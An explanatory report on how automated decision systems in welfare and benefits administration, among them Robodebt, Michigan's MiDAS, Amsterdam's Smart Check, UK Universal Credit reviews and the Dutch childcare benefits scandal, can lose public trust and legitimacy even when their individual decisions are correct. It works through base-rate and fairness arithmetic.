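# How individually correct AI decisions can cost a system the trust it depends on

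## What correctness, trust and legitimacy mean here

Governments and companies use automated systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, where to send police patrols and which online posts to remove. Operators mostly judge these systems by their individual decisions, checking whether each flag was right, whether it followed the rule and how often mistakes get through. A system can pass all these checks and still lose the cooperation of its *affected population*, the people it makes decisions about, whether or not they use it or chose it. That loss matters to the operator too, because most such systems depend on those people to report information and go along with the results.

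A small example from advertising shows how a correct decision can undermine trust. Tim Stobierski had recently started work at a publishing house and was showing his boss a Facebook feature when an advertisement for a gay cruise appeared in his feed. He was interested in men but had never told anyone. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, use the story to illustrate a loss of privacy that many users resent. An advertising engineer would consider the targeting successful, because the software had inferred Stobierski's interests correctly. A more accurate model would only have done the same thing to more people.

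### Three ways a decision can be correct

*Local correctness* means that a single decision meets the standard that applies to it. People use "correct" for three different standards. A decision is accurate if it matches the facts, for example if it finds that a claimant hid earnings and the claimant did hide them. It is rule-following if it applies the governing rule as required. It falls within an accepted error rate if it belongs to a batch with no more mistakes than the operator has agreed to tolerate.

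The error-rate standard is the odd one, because it lets a plainly wrong decision count as correct. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 honest claimants and tolerates wrongly flagging one in a hundred of them. A thousand honest people then get a letter. Each is a *false positive*, someone the system flagged and should not have, and the agency has still met its target. (What share of all its flags they make up depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that really has the property in question.)

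A decision can also follow a rule and miss the facts the rule was meant to capture. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives an example from an automated assessment of how much home care sick people need. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor who visited an amputee recorded none.

A decision can be accurate even when it breaks the rules. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) includes a category of such cases. Under Robodebt, an automated scheme, the Australian government pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments using a calculation that the law did not allow. When officials later recalculated some of the debts properly, they found that a number of people owed at least as much as the government had already taken from them. The claim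 that these people owed money was true, but the government had no lawful basis for making it in the way it did.

### Trust, and two kinds of legitimacy

*Trust* is the willingness to rely on a system or institution without checking it each time. The philosopher Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust even objects in this way. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, has stopped wondering whether it will hold. Dwork and Minow prefer the political theorist Russell Hardin's account, in which trust rests on motives. We trust people because their interests include ours to some extent, typically because they want the relationship to continue.

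Both accounts are useful, and the Facebook case shows why it helps to distinguish them. The advertising software was dependable, but the cruise advertisement gave its recipient reason to doubt whether the company's interests included his own.

Legitimacy concerns the right to hold power over people. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. *Normative legitimacy* means that the power is in fact rightful, whatever anyone believes. The idea of perceived legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced the belief to three sources: long tradition, faith in a particular ruler, and confidence in the legality of the rules. Philosophers have mostly been concerned with normative legitimacy, and they disagree about what it requires. For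 John Rawls, it depends on whether the state can justify its use of coercion. Joseph Raz asks whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement.

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) thought Weber's definition had been close to a disaster for social science. If legitimacy is only belief, then a government that loses it has merely failed at public relations, and researchers cannot explain why people stop believing. Beetham proposed replacing the definition with three questions that can be answered from public evidence. Does the power conform to established rules? Can its holders justify those rules by beliefs that they and their subordinates share? Have the subordinates done anything, such as voting or signing an agreement, that counts in their society as consent?

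His example was the British electoral system. Its results had drifted away from the votes people cast, in a society that believed in representation, so in his view its legitimacy had weakened before the public said so. Something similar could easily hold for an automated system. A survey might find people content with it only because they have not yet learned what rule it applies. Belief is still what surveys and experiments measure, so perceived legitimacy remains the workable notion for most of the evidence, but a favourable poll is weaker reassurance than it looks. (Beetham's name now travels with the definition he attacked. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, credits him with the view that legitimacy is widespread belief.)

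A power can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. Beetham observes that in most periods of history women and men shared the beliefs that justified women's subordinate place in the household, and that women expressly consented to the individual relationship. Few philosophers today would call that arrangement rightful.

For the reverse, imagine a hospital triage system that reliably steers patients to better choices than they would make alone. Under Raz's test alone, its authority would be rightful, but patients might still hate it. Abiri, who argues that legitimacy is separate from alignment, makes the same point with the example of a perfectly benevolent AI in a legitimacy crisis.

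### What a system needs from the people it decides about

None of this would matter to an operator who needed nothing from the affected population, and Beetham notes that some powerful people need very little. Slave owners with a steady supply of replacements did not depend on legitimacy, because the quality of the work hardly mattered. Many pre-modern rulers did not depend on it either, because they dealt with local chiefs and seldom with the population directly. Elsewhere, people without legitimacy may hold on to power through coercion, but they get less done. Beetham gives the example of a teacher whose pupils see no value in school. The teacher can keep order, but doing so leaves less time to teach.

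An automated system that makes decisions about people usually needs four things from them.

- Honest data. Claimants report their own earnings, and patients their own symptoms. People who expect a system to score them may change their behaviour or what they report, which is called *strategic adaptation*. Where a system's decisions shape the data behind its later decisions, there is a *feedback loop*, and bad data can persist.
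- Voluntary cooperation. Witnesses come forward, users report abusive posts, and eligible families apply for help. *Withdrawal* is what happens when they stop.
- Compliance. Most people have to follow the rules and accept the decisions most of the time without anyone forcing them to, because no operator can afford to chase everybody.
- Political permission. Legislatures, courts, voters and customers have to let the deployment go on. The fairness textbook's example is Apple's decision to make it harder for Facebook to track iPhone users, which cost Facebook revenue and enjoyed public support despite the company's protests.

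Systems differ greatly in how much of each they need. Targeted advertising needs data and permission but little obedience, while a police force that uses crime predictions needs all four.

Resentment does not automatically make people withdraw from a system, so whether they do has to be found out case by case. Dwork and Minow point out that people report distrusting the internet yet go on using it more. Beetham accepts that people obey for prudential reasons as well as moral ones, and someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may keep filling in the form whatever they think of the agency.

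### A test for sorting cases

Many automated systems anger people simply because they make mistakes. Those systems are malfunctioning, and the remedy is to make them work. This report is about systems that people would still resent if every individual error were fixed, because they object to more than inaccuracy.

In this question, "fixed" has to mean that the errors never happened, since a refund does not undo an eviction, and people go on distrusting an institution that has wronged them. An "error" has to mean a failure to meet a valid standard, such as the facts or the law, and not just the software's specification. Otherwise any program free of bugs would count as correct. The answer can also be "partly", because people may resent both a false accusation and the way an agency made it. Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people weigh how an authority decides separately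 from what it decides.

There was no error to fix in the case of the cruise advertisement, but there were errors in two of the best-known scandals in automated government.

### Robodebt

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government matched welfare records against annual income figures from the tax office. Software divided each person's income evenly across the period it covered and compared the resulting fortnightly average with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain why. If they did not, the government recorded a debt against them, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

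In a hypothetical case, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights and nothing for the other thirteen, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports zero income. Averaging spreads her $13,000 across the year's twenty-six fortnights at $500 each, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits. Every fortnightly figure is wrong even though her annual total is right. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme singled out students because their academic year does not line up with the tax year.

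That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, found that averaging as the government used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. Lawyers inside the social services department had warned in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the issue by leaving averaging out, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Holmes made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for anyone subject to an automated decision and the release of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Both concern *contestation*, a real chance to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed.

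According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. Justice Beach noted many documented deaths connected with the debts. A 2021 settlement paid about $112 million. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement with a further $475 million in compensation, which SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants will share. They can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. As of October 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the individual ones in mid-2028.

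If the calculation had used the student's actual fortnightly earnings, she would have had no debt and much less reason to be angry. Robodebt is therefore a contrast case. It was both inaccurate and unlawful on a huge scale, so the fury it caused shows only, and unsurprisingly, that people resent false and unlawful demands for money. Some of the anger was surely about the procedure, which left recipients to account for discrepancies going back as far as 2010–11. But because the bad procedure and the bad debts arrived together, there is no good way to tell from this episode how much each contributed.

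Some people answered the letters with their own income details, and officials then calculated a debt from those details. The court does not treat these debts as Robodebts, and the people who owe them get nothing from the settlement. Their case is closer to this report's subject, because any resentment they feel is harder to blame on a miscalculated debt.

### MiDAS

Michigan's version was harsher because the state accused people of fraud. Its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to search its records for discrepancies. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, contains the fullest description, though the judge took the facts largely from the plaintiffs' complaint. MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. When the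 result did not match the claim, the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who did not reply within ten days was found to have committed deliberate fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, first learned of the accusation from a letter assessing a $29,000 penalty.

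The agency says computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The widely cited 93% error rate comes from an early review of only some of the 53,633 flagged cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

A fuller count is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

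| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes roughly 44,000 reversals. The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the start, so the gap between the rows is not a clean measure of the value of human review. In any case, a process that has to reverse 44% of its fraud findings is broken, whether or not a human is involved.

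Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. In January 2024, a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement that covers only people whose money the state took without giving them a chance to be heard, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). But two agency supervisors won their appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2023) because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

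MiDAS, like Robodebt, is a contrast case because most of the scandal would disappear without the false accusations. But according to the state's review, claimants in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to, though they had not meant to cheat. The software had often correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. Without that mistake and the fourfold penalty, thousands of people would still have owed the state money and had ten days to answer an automated questionnaire about it.

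## How accurate fraud screening burdens honest claimants

Robodebt and MiDAS harmed people because their calculations were wrong. A fraud screen that is as accurate as its designers promised can also burden honest people, because it screens so many of them.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, 3% of them fraudulent. Its screen catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 240 of the 300 fraudulent claims and 970 of the 9,700 honest ones. Investigators then look into 1,210 claimants, about four in five of whom are honest.

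This is not a bad screen. Investigators who picked claims at random would find fraud 3% of the time, and with the screen they find it about 20% of the time. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of fraud that the screen catches and f the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If 30% of claims were fraudulent instead of 3%, the same screen would flag 2,400 fraudulent claims and 700 honest ones, so most of its flags would be correct.

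Even if the screen wrongly flagged only 5% of honest claims instead of 10%, investigators would still face about twice as many honest people as guilty ones, 485 compared with 240. The rate would have to fall to about 2.5% for the two groups to be equal. The agency could achieve that by flagging only the most suspicious claims, but it would then miss more of the fraud.

A flag means only that a claim is more likely than average to be fraudulent, which is true of the 1,210 flagged claims as a group. An official might therefore say that a flag is not an accusation, and that the screen makes no mistake about the 970 honest claimants, because a caseworker checks their claims, finds nothing wrong and pays them. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't account for what those claimants experience during the check.

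Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation may also delay payment. Figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy, show that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. He said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

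The burden can also build up. If an agency ran the imaginary screen every year and its mistakes were random, an honest claimant would have a 41% chance of being investigated at least once within five years. The mistakes probably wouldn't be random, though, because a screen that reacts to something lasting, such as an irregular income, will tend to pick the same honest people repeatedly and leave most of the others alone.

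### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusually careful attempt to reduce this burden. Until 2007, the city visited every welfare applicant's home. By 2019, caseworkers were choosing which applications to investigate. That year the city began designing a model called Smart Check, which it hoped would choose better. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

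The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code for Smart Check and audited the system. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information it uses, so an official can see what pushed a score up or down. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

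The city trained the model on the results of 3,400 past investigations, which were not representative of the people who apply. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The label was also subjective, as the city admitted. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias.

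The city's analysts first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Nationality and gender were not among the model's inputs, so other features must have acted as proxies for them.

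Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers for bias as well. They leaned the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Four measures of fairness

Whether Smart Check treated non-Dutch applicants worse depends partly on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Of everyone in the group, how many does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
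| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many did not warrant investigation? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, how many does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those who did not warrant investigation, how many does it flag anyway? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flags 346, 137 of them wrongly, and out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flags 530, 177 of them wrongly. A flag on a Dutch applicant is therefore more likely to be a mistake, and Dutch applicants could complain about that. But non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications have a much stronger complaint, because the model flags 44% of them, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

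Better engineering could narrow these gaps, but no imperfect screen can close all four when the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the data warranted investigation, and about 60% of the non-Dutch ones. That leaves 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. And the false positive share is just the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate:

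false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose the city adjusts the model until it wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group. Among people with nothing to investigate, it flags 26% of the Dutch (14 out of 53) and 35% of the non-Dutch (14 out of 40). If the city decides this is unfair and instead flags 30% of those with nothing to investigate in each group, it wrongly flags 16% of all Dutch applicants and 12% of all non-Dutch applicants, so the Dutch as a group carry more of the burden. The city could equalize both measures only if both groups had the same share of people with nothing to investigate, or if the screen never wrongly flagged anyone.

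The other three measures can be equalized together. If the model flagged the same share of each group and wrongly flagged the same share of each group, the false discovery rates would match too. But the false positive rates would still differ, and the model would catch a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it calls it mathematically guaranteed that reducing the gap on one measure will widen it on another. A perfect screen would wrongly flag nobody, and it would also cut the gap in the share flagged from 18 percentage points to about 13, the difference in base rates. The conflict does arise when a city has a mediocre screen and can only shift its mistakes from one group to another, which was roughly Amsterdam's situation.

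(The base rates may themselves be partly wrong. They come from judgements by city staff about which applications warranted investigation, so some of the difference between 47% and 60% could be prejudice.)

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice seems defensible, but under it, as long as the base rates differed in this way, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still have been more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant in the same position. Even if the city had explained its reasoning honestly, that person might still have had a grievance.

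### The live pilot

To reduce the bias, the city *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the statistical link between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and the need for investigation in the data used to retrain the model.

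On the test data, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost the same, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had also been wrongly flagging full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city never checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that correcting the treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postal code, and that the city would have trouble detecting such biases.

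The model went live in a 2023 pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates from June to August and the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register dates from April to July. Nobody lost benefits because of the model's flag alone. According to the register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee from the income department made the decision.

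The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check, which was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased them. The model was no better than a caseworker at finding the applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

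The model probably flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part in a pilot of this size, but that is a guess.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept, because giving up on the software also meant keeping a biased process.

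### The Participation Council's objections

Amsterdam had asked for the views of the people it meant to screen. In the fall of 2021, city employees first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters.

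In response to the council's criticism, the city changed the design, using fewer variables and dropping some that could introduce bias, such as age. The council's members still opposed the project after two more meetings, and after about six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

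De Koning doubted that any version would have satisfied the council. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the whole benefits process, and that its members were afraid of another scandal. They had some reason to be, since the Dutch government had resigned the year before over false fraud accusations against families receiving childcare benefits.

De Koning also had a decent argument on the merits. The existing process was biased, and more than half of its investigations found nothing. If Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer honest people would have been investigated, so the council would have been opposing something that helped the people it represents. The 3% figure is also not quite the right measure of the model, which screened applications for significant errors, deliberate or not.

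Still, the council had little reason to take the promised benefits on faith. Its members could reject the new process without defending the caseworkers' old one, which Van der Vliet said they had always called discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with problems that a more accurate screen would not solve: the rising cost of living, having to document every change in a claimant's life, and the distrust they felt from the city.

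The decision to cancel is mostly evidence that the model didn't work. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias", and he would have had no such difficulty if the pilot had gone well. The council's objection is better evidence of a legitimacy problem, mainly because the council sent its letter two months before the city's first test, when nobody knew how the model would perform. The council also asked the city to stop the project rather than improve it.

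Even that evidence is mixed, because van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's opposition. To that extent, the members correctly predicted a malfunction. But the complaint about proportionality would also apply to an unbiased model. I would be more confident in this reading if the city had built a working version and shown it to the council, but it never did.

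The case also provides little evidence about cooperation. Fifteen representatives opposed Smart Check, but the city has around 35,000 welfare recipients, and nobody seems to have measured whether anyone put off applying for help because of it.

### Universal Credit in the UK

Britain's systems have also malfunctioned. The tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because data falsely showed they had emigrated, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact*. The screening of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, is a better test of the arithmetic above, because the honest people it selects are supposed to get their money eventually.

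Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed. The department made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined the model in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A high-risk score pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the request. The caseworker does not see the score and also receives a control group of other requests, so a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt.

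By the DWP's figures, the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk, and the median delay for a referred request is one day. It also refers too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many people who are not UK nationals, relative to how often those referrals prove correct. These people have to find and send extra evidence. The department concluded that the model was still reasonable and proportionate.

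The department could test for bias on age, but not on the other eight characteristics that equality law protects. For those, it relies on an optional questionnaire, and too few of the people the model referred had given usable answers. Some may not have trusted the department with the information, or they may just have wanted to finish the form. Either way, the department needs claimants' cooperation to find out whether it is treating them fairly.

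Some suspicions about the DWP have not held up. The campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating the department's fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, hoping to bring a legal challenge. Foxglove reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that a human reviews every case and that the group could not prove the algorithm makes any decisions about claims. It complains that the department should have published all this before introducing the algorithm. That seems right even from the department's point of view, since the facts were reassuring and withholding them led to three years of suspicion.

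The DWP checks far more people through Targeted Case Reviews, in which it rechecks existing claims. The claimant gets a message asking for evidence and must provide it within two weeks, mostly online, or risk having payments suspended. An agent then interviews the claimant by phone and refers the case to the counter-fraud team if something looks suspicious.

DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that the department had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025 and found something wrong in 243,600 of them, or 21%. The other reviews, about 906,000, found a correct claim. Even the 243,600 incorrect claims include some from people who had made innocent mistakes and some from people the department was underpaying, who presumably benefited from the review.

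The DWP selected these cases by simple rules or at random, not by machine learning, according to the National Audit Office. In 2024–25 the reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while a separate random sample found them in 24%. These figures are hard to compare as a test of the targeting because, as the department points out, the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for expensive ones.

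There is only a little evidence about how claimants experience the reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been reviewed and concluded that there were significant questions about whether the process could stay fair. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (December 2026) gives a much angrier account. The woman says the department kept reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how an average burden may hide a few very heavy ones.

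In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to select claims for these reviews, with staff still making all the decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

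A model that selects a claimant for review refers them to an agent, not directly to fraud investigators. But that distinction may be little comfort to a claimant who has two weeks to produce the paperwork.

A better model could help honest claimants if the DWP used it to catch the same number of errors with fewer reviews. The DWP could instead do the same number of reviews and catch more errors, which would help honest claimants much less. The department expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030 but had saved only £581 million of that by March 2025, so it has a strong reason to keep the number of reviews high.

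### Food stamps in the United States

Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in 2025, American states that make too many payment errors in SNAP, the food-stamp program, must pay part of the cost of the benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, warns in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that a state might leave the program altogether. States are now spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before any money goes out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

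Michigan, the state that built MiDAS, is among those using AI. In March 2026, an official told state senators that the health and human services department had begun using it to review more cases (States Newsroom, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan wants evidence that the system works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. It also worries that the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

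The worry makes sense because the federal error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive food stamps, but not families the state has wrongly turned away. A state could therefore lower its official error rate with a screen that demands more and more proof from honest applicants, some of whom will give up. The error rate determines what the state has to pay, but it would not include the burden on these applicants.

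AI can help a benefits office without putting any claimant under suspicion. GovExec (2026) describes a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about policy, such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, and cites its sources. The tool can still give wrong answers.

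## How strict enforcement of one rule harmed thousands of Dutch families

The checks in Amsterdam and Britain mostly took up honest people's time or delayed their money. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the backdrop to Amsterdam's Smart Check, a check could leave a family owing the state a full year's benefit or several years' worth, sometimes because of a small gap in its paperwork. Yet an official could have defended most of the steps that led to these debts.

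Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of working parents. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays in advance and, after the year ends, determines how much each parent was entitled to. In 2019 about 656,000 parents received the benefit. Their childcare cost €6,500 on average, of which the state paid €4,700 and the parents €1,800, known as their own contribution. These figures come from *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), in which the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for such disputes, reviewed its own part in the affair.

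### From a flagged file to a large debt

The benefits office could not examine hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so it used a risk-classification model to pick out applications for officials to check. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic machines* (2021), uses the term "semi-automated" for systems that involve a human in this way. Some kind of selection was unavoidable, and from 2013 one of the office's stated aims was to prevent large repayment demands. (The model was only one route to a check. Officials had begun checking more systematically after 2009, and a fraud team investigated parents who used particular childminding agencies.)

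Next, an official asked the parent for proof, such as a valid contract with the childminder and evidence of payment. This was also reasonable, because the scheme had paid out large sums with few checks in advance, and some people had claimed money with login details that parents had given them. In one early case, the parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received.

Then the official found a gap, which in many cases was real. The parent might have kept no records or might not have paid her full contribution.

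The last step did most of the damage. The law did not specify what should happen when a parent could account for only part of the costs. The office decided that she was then entitled to nothing. If C is the year's childcare cost, B the benefit and P the amount the parent can prove she paid, the two possible readings are:

- all or nothing: the parent keeps B if P = C, and otherwise keeps nothing
- proportional, in its simplest form: the parent keeps B × P/C

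A parent with the average figures for 2019 who can prove everything except €190 would repay €137 under the proportional reading and €4,700, about 34 times as much, under the all-or-nothing reading. The Council discusses a real case in which a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros, though its legal working group has since qualified that example.

The office's argument for the strict reading was that if it took back only the unpaid contribution, parents would lose nothing by not paying, because it caught few of them. This has some merit, since a parent who deliberately skips €190 and risks €4,700 will lose on average if the office catches more than 4% of such parents. But the threat can only deter people who underpay on purpose, not parents who have mislaid a receipt.

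The office decided on reclaims for 2005 to 2009 only between 2009 and 2014, so parents could face demands for several years at once, totalling tens of thousands of euros. Until the Council imposed a five-year limit in 2016, the office could go back any number of years.

The office also deducted old debts from new benefits. It reclaimed one family's childcare benefit for 2007 and 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding their benefits for rent, healthcare and children. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague found that this had created a snowball effect and that the state had to compensate the children as well as their mother, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

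### How the courts kept the rule in place

Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State. In the first cases about reductions to zero, in 2011 and 2012, the parents had proved none or almost none of their costs, and the Council accepted the office's reading of the law. The judges gave weight to parliament's decision to leave out a hardship clause, although the Council's own advisory branch had warned that a mass scheme needed one. From the end of 2012, the Council applied the same reading to parents who had proved part of their costs.

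The district court in Rotterdam disagreed and was already applying a proportional reading. It explained its reasons in a letter, which judges from both courts discussed in February 2014, but the Council never replied. The Council's members debated the rule again in 2014 and 2016, but some later said they had found it hard to raise their unease about individual outcomes because colleagues put so much weight on consistency.

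After reports of benefit fraud, members of parliament repeatedly told the responsible minister to be stricter. In 2014, they voted down a request to investigate how harsh the reclaims were.

The Council tried to soften the rule without abandoning it. It told the office to ignore rounding differences and steered about a hundred cases into settlements. Each settlement gave one family an acceptable result, but the Council now believes the settlements also kept it from looking for a general solution. Nobody recorded the settlements, so the district courts did not know about them.

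The Council changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. One concerned parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for about €2,174 of the first payment and €8,016 of the second. Under the Council's earlier reading of the statute, they owed the full €31,874. The Council now held that the same statute required the office to weigh the size of the shortfall against the consequences for the family.

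In its 2021 review, the Council concluded that it could and should have done this earlier, and it apologised for failing to give parents the protection they were entitled to expect. It described its position before 2019 as a legal trap that it had created itself. It still thinks the strict outcome was appropriate when parents could not account for anything.

The legal scholar Besselink finds the apology unconvincing because he thinks the law never provided a basis for the strict reading. The Council acknowledges that most scholars who have commented agree with him about that reading, though a minority defend it. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said the tax office had no legal duty to make such demands and the courts therefore had no duty to approve them (DutchNews, *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

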